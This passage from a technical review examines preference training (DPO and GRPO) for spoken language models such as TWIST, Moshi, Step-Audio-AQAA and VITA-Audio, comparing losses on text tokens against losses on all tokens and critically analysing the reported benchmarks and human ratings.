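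Higuchi and colleagues found a similar disagreement without preference training. At their largest audiobook scale, their text model's continuations had a lower perplexity than their textless model's (172.7 against 189.1), but a language model judge rated the textless model's higher (3.05 against 2.87 out of 5). Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) still use perplexity as a stand-in for coherence when comparing models in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, though they caution that the result can depend on how well the scoring model suits the material. Measuring with an imperfect score is less risky than training on it, because training pushes a model toward outputs whose flaws the score misses.

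### Listeners heard a smaller improvement

For the human evaluation, Lin and colleagues took 100 prompts and had ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each continuation. The raters judged relevance, coherence, meaning and grammar from 1 to 5 and were told to ignore sound quality. They heard continuations from the 7B model before preference training and after two rounds of it on LibriSpeech, as well as the original audiobook continuations resynthesized with the vocoder.

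| Continuation | Listeners | GPT-4o | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST 7B before preference training | 3.48 | 2.70 | 2.03 |
| TWIST 7B after two rounds | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.22 |
| Original audiobook | 3.50 | 4.25 | 2.89 |

The listeners' rating rose by 0.25. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (about ±0.07) do not overlap. But GPT-4o's rating rose by 0.86 on the same scale, more than three times as much.

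The audiobook results make the size of the improvement hard to estimate. Listeners rated the real continuations about the same as the untrained model's, while GPT-4o rated the real ones far higher. Lin and colleagues explain that an audiobook sentence may depend on earlier pages that the listeners never heard. This is plausible, but GPT-4o lacked those pages too. It may have recognized some of the books from its training data, or it may read more carefully than a crowd worker who is paid 50 cents for ten recordings. If the listeners barely distinguished good continuations from bad ones, their ratings would understate the improvement.

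GPT-4o's ratings could also overstate the improvement. Its instructions contain nearly the same five-point scale as Mistral's, and both models read transcripts, so a habit that raises Mistral's ratings may well raise GPT-4o's too. Across the continuations, GPT-4o's ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.51 with the listeners'. Mistral's own ratings are the least informative, because the training aimed to raise them. By the end, Mistral rated the model's speech above the real audiobooks. The model improved according to all three judges, but their ratings differ on whether the improvement was modest or large.

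### Preference pairs without a judge

In *Slamming*, Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025) wanted to train a competitive textless model on one GPU in a day. To avoid the compute needed to sample and score continuations, they looked for preferences that already existed in text.

The experiments used SWAG, a dataset in which each opening sentence comes with several possible endings, only one of them sensible. The opening became the prompt, the sensible ending became the chosen response, and a randomly selected wrong ending became the rejected one. No model had to score the endings, because SWAG's compilers had already labeled the correct one. A text-to-speech system generated the audio in four voices. Removing repetitive examples left about 47,000 spoken preference pairs.

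Maimon and colleagues spent 30 minutes of their 24-hour budget on DPO, which improved results on all their measures. They found that training for longer brought no further benefit and could do harm. To see whether DPO still helped after more pre-training, they also ran it on a version of the 358-million-parameter model that had trained for longer on two A100s. Its sBLIMP score rose from 58.5% to 61.1%, Spoken StoryCloze from 58.2% to 61.3%, and Topic StoryCloze from 80.7% to 84.2%. These gains of about three points are smaller than the largest that Lin and colleagues obtained, but they took a tiny fraction of the computation.

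There is reason to discount the StoryCloze gains somewhat, because StoryCloze and SWAG are nearly the same task, picking the sensible ending. DPO on SWAG trains the model to give sensible endings a higher probability, and StoryCloze measures whether it does so on new stories. The gain on sBLIMP, which tests grammar, is more surprising, since SWAG's wrong endings are wrong in meaning rather than grammar.

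The evidence from generated speech is mixed. Perplexity fell from 67.3 to 46.6, but perplexity proved a poor guide for Align-SLM. Auto-BLEU, which measures repetition, rose from 3.25 to 3.75 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and repeated phrases by themselves lower perplexity. Maimon and colleagues noticed the repetition in early tests and countered it with a penalty that makes recently used tokens less likely during generation.

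In Align-SLM, by contrast, repetition decreased. With Mistral's ratings, the 1.3B model's auto-BLEU fell from 2.80 to 2.20. This is likely because Lin and colleagues took the rejected responses from the model's own output and deliberately included repetitive ones, so the model learned to avoid a mistake it was making. A wrong ending from SWAG, however, is a fluent sentence read clearly by a synthetic voice. It can teach the model which ending makes sense, but it contains none of the loops and broken phrases that a textless model can produce.

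Maimon and colleagues also tried mixing text with speech during pre-training, but within their one-day budget the model did worse than with speech alone. Because this result comes from pre-training on a very small budget, it is weak evidence against text guidance in larger models.

### What has followed

*Slamming* appears to be the only other published experiment with preference training on a textless model, and no one seems to have independently replicated Align-SLM. Researchers have instead applied preference training to spoken dialogue. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 preference pairs from conversations for *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. The pairs cover issues such as interruptions, which do not arise when a model continues an audiobook. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* combines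 rewards for meaning, audio quality and emotional consistency in a single DPO objective.

Work on textless models has focused on improving speech tokens. *ZeroSyl* (2026), for example, uses units about the size of a syllable. Higuchi and colleagues use six streams of tokens from different layers of a speech encoder to give the model both fine phonetic detail and broader patterns. They describe no preference training, but their largest model, which has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 6 million hours of speech, scores 72.9% on sBLIMP and 90.5% on Topic StoryCloze, compared with 62.3% and 86.8% for the best version of Align-SLM.

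That model trained on vastly more speech than TWIST, but Higuchi and colleagues also ran a matched comparison. With 1.2 billion parameters and 60,000 hours of audiobooks, replacing an older single stream of tokens with their six streams raised both sBLIMP and Topic StoryCloze by 9.4 points. Preference training had raised TWIST 7B's scores by 3.5 and 11.4 points, respectively. The starting models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a textless model's grammar depends heavily on its tokens, while preference training does more for topical coherence. Nobody seems to have tried preference training on a model with the newer tokens, so whether the two gains would add up is unknown.

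## Developers' reports on text-guided models

Three teams that build text-guided models report trying DPO on text and speech tokens together. All three ended up computing the loss on text tokens only, at least for preferences about what the model says, but only one published figures comparing the two approaches.

### Masked speech tokens in Step-Audio-AQAA

Step-Audio-AQAA, a 130-billion-parameter voice model from June 2025, interleaves 10 text tokens with 15 speech tokens. In *Step-Audio-AQAA*, StepFun's team reports that some of the text and audio no longer matched after they ran DPO on all tokens. They suspected that DPO had partly damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, so they masked those tokens in the loss.

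The observation is plausible because a full-token loss also penalizes the speech in rejected replies. However, the team gives no word error rates for the two versions and does not describe the preference pairs or the judge. Too high a learning rate could have caused the same damage. Chen and colleagues later tested masking under controlled conditions.

The finished model reveals little about what masked DPO achieved, because the team averaged the weights of three models to make it:

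$$W_{\text{final}}=\frac{5\,W_{\text{SFT1}}+5\,W_{\text{SFT2}}+W_{\text{DPO}}}{11}$$

SFT1 and SFT2 are the models after the first and second stages of supervised fine-tuning. DPO started from SFT1, because the second stage had strengthened some abilities, such as singing, at the expense of others. If $\delta$ is the change that the second stage made to the first-stage weights, and $\Delta$ the change that DPO made to them, the average becomes

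$$W_{\text{final}}=W_{\text{SFT1}}+\tfrac{5}{11}\,\delta+\tfrac{1}{11}\,\Delta$$

The final model therefore keeps about 9% of the change that preference training made to the weights. Behavior does not change in proportion to weights, so the effect on behavior could be larger or smaller than 9%. But a team that had seen large benefits from DPO would probably have kept more of the change.

Human raters preferred the merged model to Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni in seven of nine categories, including logical reasoning and role-playing. It did worse at singing and at following instructions about the voice. The raters did not hear a version without DPO, so these results cannot show whether preference training helped.

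### What happened when the model spoke without text

The same team compared five output formats, with GPT-4o scoring the replies:

| Output format | Chat | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech tokens only | 1.72 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 text, 50 speech | 1.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 text, 5 speech | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All text first, then speech | 4.01 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10 text, 15 speech | 4.03 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

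The unrounded scores are all multiples of 1/95, so the test probably had 95 prompts. If each reply was marked as either factual or not, the speech-only version gave 3 factual replies and the 10:15 version gave 64. The 10:15 version also gave 9 more factual replies than the version that wrote all the text first, though that difference could be due to chance.

The odd result is the 3:5 format, which did worse than speech alone even though 37.5% of its tokens are text, compared with 40% for 10:15. The team's explanation is that quality improves when the text adequately covers the speech that follows it. This can be checked with the ten-second reply used earlier, which has 40 text tokens and about 417 speech tokens:

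| Format | Speech in one block | Text tokens spoken in that time | Text tokens supplied | Speech generated before the last text block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15 | 0.36 s | 1.4 | 10 | 1.1 s |
| 3:5 | 0.12 s | 0.5 | 3 | 1.6 s |
| 6:50 | 1.20 s | 4.8 | 6 | 7.2 s |

With 3:5, the text gets ahead of the speech almost as fast as with 10:15. Both formats supply more than six times as much text as each block of speech needs, and the text of the reply is complete before the audio is two seconds long. Low text coverage may explain why 6:50 did badly, since its text barely keeps ahead of the speech and a fast talker would catch up, but it cannot explain why 3:5 did even worse.

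Something else must have gone wrong with 3:5. The cause may be that the model has to switch between text and speech 14 times to write this reply, rather than 4, and that blocks of three tokens often split a phrase. Or the training run may have failed, since a model that writes text should give at least one relevant reply out of 95. The paper also mislabels 3:5 as 6:50 in its list of formats, so a mistake in the experiment or the table is conceivable.

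The large difference between speech alone and 10:15 is easier to believe, because it agrees with what Zeng and colleagues found when GLM-4-Voice answered questions in text and in speech. But the experiment varies the output format, not the preference signal. It shows that this model needed text to answer well, but not how much preference training would have improved the speech-only version. TWIST also started from a low level and gained a lot from DPO.

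Step-Audio-AQAA's backbone had learned from data that alternated text and audio, and its developers did not try to build a strong speech-only model for comparison. Its results therefore don't show the best that a textless model can do. The developers list as an open question whether a model can generate meaningful speech tokens without text guidance.

### Preference pairs from live conversations

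Wu and colleagues worked with Moshi, a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. Every 80 milliseconds, Moshi generates one text token and eight speech tokens and takes in eight tokens of the user's audio. Each text token is either part of a word Moshi is saying or padding that keeps the text in time with the audio. Ten seconds of output contains 125 text tokens, many of them padding, and 1,000 speech tokens.

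To collect realistic failures, the team put Moshi online and let people talk to it about anything. They transcribed the users' speech with Whisper and then deleted the recordings for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text model, read the transcripts and scored each of Moshi's replies on helpfulness, safety, accuracy, instruction following and tone. It also assessed whether Moshi had interrupted the user or failed to answer. A separate program also looked for timing problems, since language models don't judge timestamps reliably.

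Each flagged reply became the rejected response in a preference pair. If its content was bad, Mistral wrote a better reply, and a text-to-speech system read it in Moshi's voice. If the only problem was that Moshi had interrupted the user, the chosen response used the same words but started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral supplied an answer. The text-to-speech system also recreated the user's side of the conversation.

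The pipeline produced 283,740 pairs, of which 154,301 had unique contexts. Among these, 57% had only timing problems, 20% only content problems, and 23% both. Long silences were by far the most common timing problem, so Wu and colleagues kept fewer of those pairs in their final mix of 93,490, which raised the share with content problems to 73%.

A language model judged transcripts for Moshi, as in Align-SLM. The chosen responses in Align-SLM came from the model being trained, but many of Moshi's came from a much stronger text model. Moshi could therefore learn from its preference pairs to say things it would rarely have said on its own, which makes it hard to attribute any difference between the two projects to the text tokens.

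### How a text loss can teach timing

Wu and colleagues apply their main preference loss to text tokens only. They first included both text and audio tokens, but training was unstable and the results were poor. They write that the loss would ideally use the probability of the text averaged over all the audio that could accompany it. Because computing that average is infeasible, they use the probability of the text given the audio in the pair.

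They also divide each response's log-ratio by its length. In the notation used earlier, the loss for a pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{r_T(y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{r_T(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Without the division, a long response could dominate the comparison simply because it has more terms.

A loss that leaves out speech tokens can still teach Moshi when to speak, because each position in its text stream corresponds to a fixed interval of time. Suppose Moshi interrupts a user for one second, which spans 12 or 13 text positions. The rejected response has word tokens in some of those positions, while the chosen one has only padding. The loss therefore makes padding more likely while the user is talking, and the speech tokens, which depend on the text, should then encode silence. In an interleaved model like Step-Audio-AQAA, the text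 tokens lack this timing information because they record the words but not when each one begins.

### The loss that included speech did worse

Wu and colleagues then compared several versions of the loss on the same data. They averaged accuracy over three sets of spoken factual questions and over two safety benchmarks, ALERT and XSTest. ALERT consists of harmful requests, while XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

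| Training of Moshi | Factual questions (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| DPO on text tokens | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text and speech tokens in one sum | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| Separate DPO losses for text and speech, added together | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO on text tokens, next-token training on speech | 34.3 | 78.3 |

The text-token loss improved both averages. Including speech tokens in the loss erased these gains and left Moshi slightly worse than before. The paper's discussion suggests that adding audio can help safety a little, but this is true only of the version with next-token training on speech, which answered fewer factual questions than any other version.

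Wu and colleagues point out that their chosen responses had better content or timing but not necessarily better sound. The speech terms in the loss would then add mostly noise. They may also have misled training if the chosen audio came from the text-to-speech system and the rejected audio was Moshi's own, because the model could then learn to tell the two apart by sound and learn nothing about the answer. The paper is unclear about whether this happened. Its text describes keeping Moshi's original audio, but the caption of its diagram describes the system synthesizing both sides.

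This is strong evidence against a full-token loss on these pairs, but weaker evidence against full-token losses in general. Wu and colleagues report one result for each version, without error bars, and don't mention tuning the learning rate separately for the versions that included speech.

### Most of the gain came from pairs about silence

Another experiment complicates the success of the text-token loss. Wu and colleagues trained Moshi on different kinds of pair and also recorded how many words it produced before reaching 20 padding tokens, a number that goes up when replies become longer or faster:

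| Pairs used | Number of pairs | Factual questions (%) | Safety (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content problems only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Moshi interrupts | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Moshi stays silent | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| All pairs with unique contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

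Training on pairs that corrected only the content of a reply barely improved Moshi's factual accuracy, and safety got worse. Pairs that taught Moshi to answer instead of staying silent produced nearly all of the improvement alone. The comparison is uneven because there were more than twice as many of these pairs, but adding the other kinds to them made little further difference.

Talking more would plausibly raise these scores, since a silent model can't answer a factual question and a longer reply has more chances to include the answer. Results with ordinary DPO, which doesn't divide by length, support this explanation: the word count and factual accuracy barely changed, at 24.1 and 36.2%. Safety still rose to 75.4%, so that gain depends less on talkativeness. With a larger $\beta$ of 2.0, which keeps the model closer to the reference, the length-normalized loss gave a word count of 34.5,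 factual accuracy of 38.2% and a safety score of 79.3%.

Preference training on text tokens therefore changed Moshi's behavior, mostly for the better. But much of the change in factual accuracy may have come from learning to respond rather than learning which response is correct. Wu and colleagues do not give word counts for the versions of the loss that included speech, so part of the text-token loss's advantage could also come from making Moshi talk more.

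### Effects on the voice and on longer conversations

The text-token loss did no obvious harm to Moshi's pronunciation, since the word error rate between its text and a transcript of its speech fell from 5.7% to 4.9%. But when the team used the same preference pairs to train a version with a slightly different voice, its word error rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9% and its word count from 19.3 to 91.3. This version still improved by 11 points on safety and by 1 point on factual questions. Early trials with a very different voice sometimes failed completely. The loss covers only text, but the text probabilities depend on the audio in each pair, which was in a different voice from that of the model being trained.

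Some damage did not show up in the benchmarks. After training on content pairs alone, Moshi sometimes made noises when the user was silent. Wu and colleagues therefore also talked to their models before choosing one, and found that performance could peak after about 30% of one pass over the data.

People held four hours of conversation with each version of Moshi, and annotators rated the transcripts. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the preference-trained model scored higher for coherence, engagement and helpfulness. In longer conversations it was still rated more engaging, but the results for coherence and helpfulness were mixed. Most of the preference pairs corrected the first bad reply in a conversation, which may be why the benefits were clearest early on. Because the annotators didn't hear the conversations, their ratings can't show whether the training harmed the voice.

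### Separate preferences for words and sound

A developer can match the loss to the reason for the preference instead of choosing either text or speech for every pair. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, using a model built on a text model with 1.7 billion parameters. At each turn, the model transcribes what the user said, writes its whole reply as text, and then generates the speech. The team calls the transcript and written reply a chain of thought, although they are not reasoning.

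They sampled replies to conversations from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls, and built four sets of pairs:

| Preference | How the team chose the better reply | Number of pairs | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Qwen2.5-72B scores the written reply, with a filter for repetition | 51,100 | Text |
| Audio quality | UTMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings | 32,000 | Speech |
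| Intelligibility | Fewest differences between the text and a transcript of the audio | 61,000 | Speech |
| Emotion | Similarity to the emotion in the real caller's reply | 21,600 | Speech |

In the three sets about sound, both responses in a pair have the same text. The loss therefore compares two ways of saying the same words, and the model can learn to avoid the worse one without any penalty on the words themselves. For the preferences about meaning, the speech terms should be zero, because the judge reads only the text and the model finishes writing it before it speaks.

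Arora and colleagues also tried applying the meaning preferences to text and speech together, and adding SFT on the speech. They report in a footnote that applying the preferences to text alone gave the strongest and most stable improvements, but they include no figures.

The results below come from one training run per model. The single-reward row combines several models, each trained on the kind of pair that matches the column:

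| Model | Meaning, rated by Qwen2.5-7B (0–10) | Audio quality (UTMOS) | Word error rate (%) | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1 | 2.29 |
| Trained on the matching reward | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Meaning, audio quality and intelligibility | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0 | not reported |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 3.00 |

The speech losses had the larger effects. Training on audio quality raised the predicted listener rating by 0.90, and training on intelligibility nearly halved the word error rate. Intelligibility training addresses errors that a text-token loss can't, where the written sentence is right but the spoken one is wrong. The system generates ten recordings of each reply and keeps the one whose transcript best matches the text, which lowers the absolute error rates, but all the chain-of-thought versions had the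 same advantage.

Meaning improved slightly. Its rating rose by 0.15 points, and the trained model's reply beat the original model's in 55.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%, and repetition also decreased. Since the evaluation used transcripts of the finished audio, the improvement in the text evidently carried over to the speech. But the judge was a smaller model from the same family as the one that labeled the pairs, and it used the same prompt, so it may share that model's biases.

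The replies in the examples were modest. When asked "Do you have class on Friday?", the original model talked about lunch and hair. The trained model answered no, then added that it had class on Saturday and so was going to a wedding. In other examples, it responded to a story with little more than "Yeah, I know, I know", which is coherent but gives the caller nothing to respond to.

Combining the rewards mostly worked. The model trained on meaning, audio quality and intelligibility had the lowest word error rate, perhaps because cleaner audio is also easier to transcribe. The exception was emotion, which improved when trained alone but became worse than before preference training when all four rewards were combined. Arora and colleagues suspect that the meaning reward encourages safe, generic replies with little emotion. They do not report an emotion rank for the model with three rewards,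 so one of the rewards for sound could equally be the cause.

A full-duplex version, which produces speech in two-second blocks, improved less clearly. Its rating for meaning rose only from 5.95 to 6.00. Its perplexity improved from 42.3 to 25.0, but lower perplexity did not lead to better continuations in Align-SLM.

Together with the Moshi results, these experiments suggest that speech tokens are not inherently a bad target for preference training. Including them made Moshi worse when the pairs differed in content or timing, but helped here, where the words were identical and the label was about the sound. The models and data differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with a preference loss working best on the tokens responsible for the preference.

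### An outside test of a reinforcement-trained Moshi

Developers usually test their own models, but *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Moshi and a version called Moshi-RL. Moshi-RL comes from a later project than Wu and colleagues' model. Ohashi and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning to improve several aspects of conversational timing and responsiveness. The benchmark paper does not specify which tokens their loss covered, so its results are evidence about preference training for a text-guided model but not about loss scope.

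The clearest change was in timing. In recorded casual conversations, Moshi-RL took a turn at 95.8% of the points where the human partner had, compared with 73.1% for Moshi, and its average delay fell from 1.60 to 0.58 seconds. Both models talked over the user's pauses in 25.5% of cases, but Moshi-RL started speaking sooner after a pause began. It may also have become slightly more likely to stop when the user said something like "uh-huh".

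For content, Fukuda and colleagues used synthetic conversations made of linked factual questions. GPT-5 nano rated each reply, and they converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. They varied how much of the conversation the model received before the question:

| Earlier conversation | Relevance, Moshi → Moshi-RL | Consistency, Moshi → Moshi-RL | Correctness, Moshi → Moshi-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
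| None | 60.6 → 68.4 | 54.1 → 50.2 | 11.1 → 14.6 |
| User's turns, with the model's own replies | 72.3 → 77.9 | 64.0 → 65.1 | 21.6 → 24.0 |
| User's turns, with the correct replies | 72.8 → 71.9 | 70.5 → 69.7 | 26.6 → 26.8 |

When each model built its own conversation history, Moshi-RL gave more relevant replies than Moshi, but its advantage in correctness was within the margin of error. When both models received the same correct history, Moshi-RL had no advantage on any of the three measures. The training seems to have helped Moshi get into a sensible conversation, but there is little sign that it improved the model's knowledge or reasoning.

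Moshi tends to open with a greeting, which can overlap with the user's first words. Fukuda and colleagues added five seconds of silence before the user spoke, in casual conversations without earlier context. This raised Moshi's relevance score from 62.3 to 77.1 without further training, close to the 78.3 that Moshi-RL scored without the added silence.

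## A controlled comparison of training all tokens and training text tokens

Moshi's preference pairs differed in content or timing, so its experiments could not show whether a full-token loss does better when the judge also evaluates the voice. Chen and colleagues tested that case in WavAlign, released in April 2026. They trained VITA-Audio, an interleaved model, with DPO and GRPO, applying each method both to all tokens and to text tokens only. They also tried some of the methods on Kimi-Audio, a parallel model.

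### Training data and settings

The training set contains 13,510 spoken instructions. About half are problems in math, science, logic or code, and about 1,800 concern emotion, volume or speaking pace. Only 74 come from collections of unsafe requests.

Each instruction gave at most one DPO pair, made from the best and worst of eight replies. The selection rule sets no minimum quality, so the chosen reply may still be poor.

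For GRPO, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the audio of replies in groups of four and scored each reply from 1 to 5. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, and the drift penalty on both text and speech had a coefficient of 0.01. The paper does not give DPO's $\beta$ or describe separate tuning for the all-token and text-token losses.

### Full-token DPO did serious damage

OpenAudioBench tests knowledge and reasoning with five sets of spoken questions. VStyle tests expressive speech, such as role play and empathy, on a five-point scale. The averages for VITA-Audio were:

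| Training of VITA-Audio | OpenAudioBench | VStyle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| Full-token DPO | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| Text-token DPO | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| Full-token GRPO | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| Text-token GRPO | 56.2 | 2.56 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.4 | not reported |
| Final method (SFT and text-token GRPO together) | 57.6 | 2.91 |

Full-token DPO lowered the OpenAudioBench average by almost 20 points and brought the VStyle average close to the bottom of its scale. The empathy score fell from 4.01 to 1.05. Text-token DPO avoided this collapse but did not improve the model. Its OpenAudioBench average was slightly below the untrained model's, and its VStyle average was practically the same.

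Restricting the loss to text tokens mattered far less under GRPO. The text-token version led by 0.8 points on OpenAudioBench and 0.13 on VStyle, compared with 19.3 and 1.34 under DPO. Across all 18 tests, including nine from a third benchmark, VoiceBench, text-token GRPO scored higher on 16 and tied on one. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the scores come from the same two trained models and one unusually good training run could raise many of them at once.

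The damage to content also varies a lot between benchmarks. Full-token DPO reduced the score from 60.6 to 20.1 on OpenAudioBench's Alpaca questions, but only from 3.83 to 3.60 on VoiceBench's AlpacaEval questions. The average score on VoiceBench's four reasoning and instruction tests was 51.9 before DPO, 48.3 after full-token DPO and 52.1 after text-token DPO. The two benchmarks use different judges (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Full-token DPO clearly harmed VITA-Audio's expressive speech, but the harm to its answers could be anywhere from modest to severe.

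On Kimi-Audio, full-token DPO lowered OpenAudioBench from 69.1 to 61.8 and VStyle from 2.56 to 1.70. Full-token GRPO scored 69.2 and 2.65, slightly better than the original model on both. These results confirm that full-token DPO can do harm, but there is no text-token DPO or GRPO run for Kimi-Audio, so they don't show whether excluding speech tokens from the loss would have prevented it. The final method scored 70.8 and 2.90, but it differs from full-token GRPO both in its use of SFT and in which tokens the loss covers.

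GRPO may have tolerated speech tokens because it caps each update and penalizes drift, whereas DPO can make the speech in both replies less likely while its loss keeps falling. Continually training on newly scored replies may also have helped GRPO. Chen and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### Labels that mix words and sound

The DPO labels give content and voice equal weight, so a text-token loss sometimes reinforces the wording of a response that was preferred for how it sounded. This may be one reason text-token DPO did not beat the untrained model.

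These labels should suit a full-token loss better than Moshi's did, because that loss includes the tokens that produced the voice. The full-token loss still failed, either because the information about sound was too weak or noisy to help, or because DPO was too unstable to use it.

The voice scores probably determined fewer labels than their equal weight suggests. Chen and colleagues had people rate about eight VITA-Audio replies to each of 40 prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, the average variance was 1.07 for content ratings and 0.39 for voice ratings. If the judge's content and voice scores varied as much as these ratings did, and independently of each other, the voice scores would account for about 27% of the variance in their average. The judge also agreed with people less about voices than about content.

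### Imitation and preference in one loss

SFT alone raised VITA-Audio's score on the style-instruction part of VStyle from 1.76 to 2.29, but made the model worse at answering questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that a small training set covering many skills overwrote some of the model's existing knowledge. Running GRPO afterwards did not reverse the decline.

Their final method therefore applies both losses at every step:

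$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{GRPO}}^{\text{text}}$$

SFT still covers both text and speech. The weight $\lambda$ depends on the scores $R$ of the four replies:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}}=0.8\;\sigma\bigl(k(R_{\max}-3)\bigr)\;\min\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{4},\,1\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the best score and $k$ sets how sharply the weight responds to it. GRPO gets more weight when at least one reply is good and the scores are well spread out. With $k$ set to 1 for illustration, scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a weight of about 0.22. Scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 give only 0.01, and four identical scores give zero, which leaves a pure SFT step. To avoid sudden jumps, the method moves the actual weight only a tenth of the way toward each new value.

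Chen and colleagues then varied the mixture. They measured content by averaging scores on the four VoiceBench tests above. The rows for SFT alone and GRPO alone show the same average, calculated from their main results.

| Tokens in the preference loss | Mixture | VoiceBench, four tests | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SFT alone | 50.0 | 2.59 |
| All | GRPO alone | 52.0 | 2.43 |
| All | Half SFT, half GRPO | 48.7 | 2.48 |
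| All | Adaptive weight | 48.8 | 2.50 |
| Text | GRPO alone | 53.1 | 2.56 |
| Text | Half SFT, half GRPO | 52.6 | 2.60 |
| Text | 70% SFT, 30% GRPO | 49.9 | 2.72 |
| Text | Adaptive weight, no smoothing | 53.2 | 2.53 |
| Text | Adaptive weight, smoothed | 55.2 | 2.92 |

The choice of which tokens to train matters more when GRPO is mixed with SFT than when it is used alone. On the content measure, training only text tokens beats training all tokens by 1.1 points without SFT, 3.9 points in the equal mixture and 6.4 points with the adaptive weight. SFT and all-token GRPO may conflict, because SFT moves the speech tokens toward the reference recordings while GRPO moves them toward outputs the judge scored highly.

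Oddly, both all-token mixtures score lower on content than either SFT or full-token GRPO alone. The two losses could interfere with each other, but variation between training runs could also contribute, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how large that variation is.

The adaptive weight is hard to interpret too. Chen and colleagues report that $\lambda$ began at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55, near the fixed value of 0.5 that gave much lower scores. They attribute the low early values partly to the high variance of the replies, but in their formula higher variance increases the weight. A final value of 0.35 also requires the scores in a group to have a variance of at least 1.75, which is higher than the variance of the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5. The method performed best in their tests, but their explanation of its behavior is incomplete.

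The results also depend on the smoothing. When the weight moved only a hundredth of the way at each step, the content average dropped to 51.0, while VStyle stayed at 2.88. Sampling eight replies instead of four raised the content average to 57.2, apparently by helping the model find better answers, but barely changed the voice, with VStyle at 2.90.

### Nearly unrelated gradients

To see how text and speech training interact, Chen and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on text tokens, $g_T$, and the gradient of the loss on speech tokens, $g_S$, in separate passes through the network. They compared the directions with the cosine:

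$$\cos(g_T,g_S)=\frac{\langle g_T,g_S\rangle}{\lVert g_T\rVert\,\lVert g_S\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that improving the text also improves the speech, as measured by the loss, and −1 means that it makes the speech worse. The average cosine was close to 0, so a small step on the text does little on average to help or hurt the speech. The cosines varied widely, though, so individual steps can do either. Under the preference losses, the text gradients were larger than the speech gradients.

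Chen and colleagues conclude that preference training gives the speech tokens a weak, noisy signal, which can accumulate until it damages rhythm and tone. This is plausible, but a cosine near zero doesn't show that the signal is noise, because two useful signals can also be unrelated, such as one for naming the right city and one for pausing in the right place.

The difference in gradient size fits the GRPO results well, because dropping the smaller part of the gradient should not change much. It fits the DPO results less well, because dropping that part prevented a collapse. A small gradient can still do a lot of damage if it moves the model in a harmful direction at every step. Tracking the probability the model assigns to ordinary, clear speech during training would help to test this.

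### The text was graded more often than the speech

The two content benchmarks, OpenAudioBench and VoiceBench, grade VITA-Audio's text output, which is the part of the reply that the text-token loss trains. They don't measure errors in the audio, so they provide little evidence of how much of the improvement a user would hear.

VStyle does grade the speech, but its judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also provided the rewards for GRPO. The model trained with the final method may therefore have learned some of this judge's preferences as well as better speech. Text-token GRPO without SFT used the same judge and barely changed the VStyle average, so the shared judge is unlikely to fully explain the final method's improvement.

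A listening study gives more independent evidence. Three people compared each pair of replies without knowing which model had produced each one. They preferred the final method's reply to the original model's in 63.8% of cases for helpfulness and 66.2% for naturalness, and preferred the original's in 20.0% for both. Overall, they preferred the final method's reply in 68.8% of cases and the original's in 17.5%. The paper reports 80 test items in one place and 40 in another, but only 80 fits the percentages, since 63.8% is 51 wins out of 80 but would be 25.5 out of 40.

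The study supports the full recipe over no training. Listeners did not compare training on text tokens with training on all tokens, so their preferences can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of tokens included in the loss.

Chen and colleagues also did not test a textless model, so their results do not imply that DPO on speech tokens would fail there. It worked in Align-SLM, where the speech tokens had to carry the words that the judge scored. In VITA-Audio, the text tokens already carried the words, so preference labels about words are less useful for training its speech tokens than for training a textless model's.

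### A second team got the opposite result

In August 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues published the closest thing to a replication, *Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs*. They applied the same combination of SFT and text-token GRPO to another interleaved model, Step-Audio-2-mini, training it for emotional conversation in Chinese on 140,000 synthetic exchanges. In some exchanges the user states what they want, while in others they convey it mostly through tone of voice.

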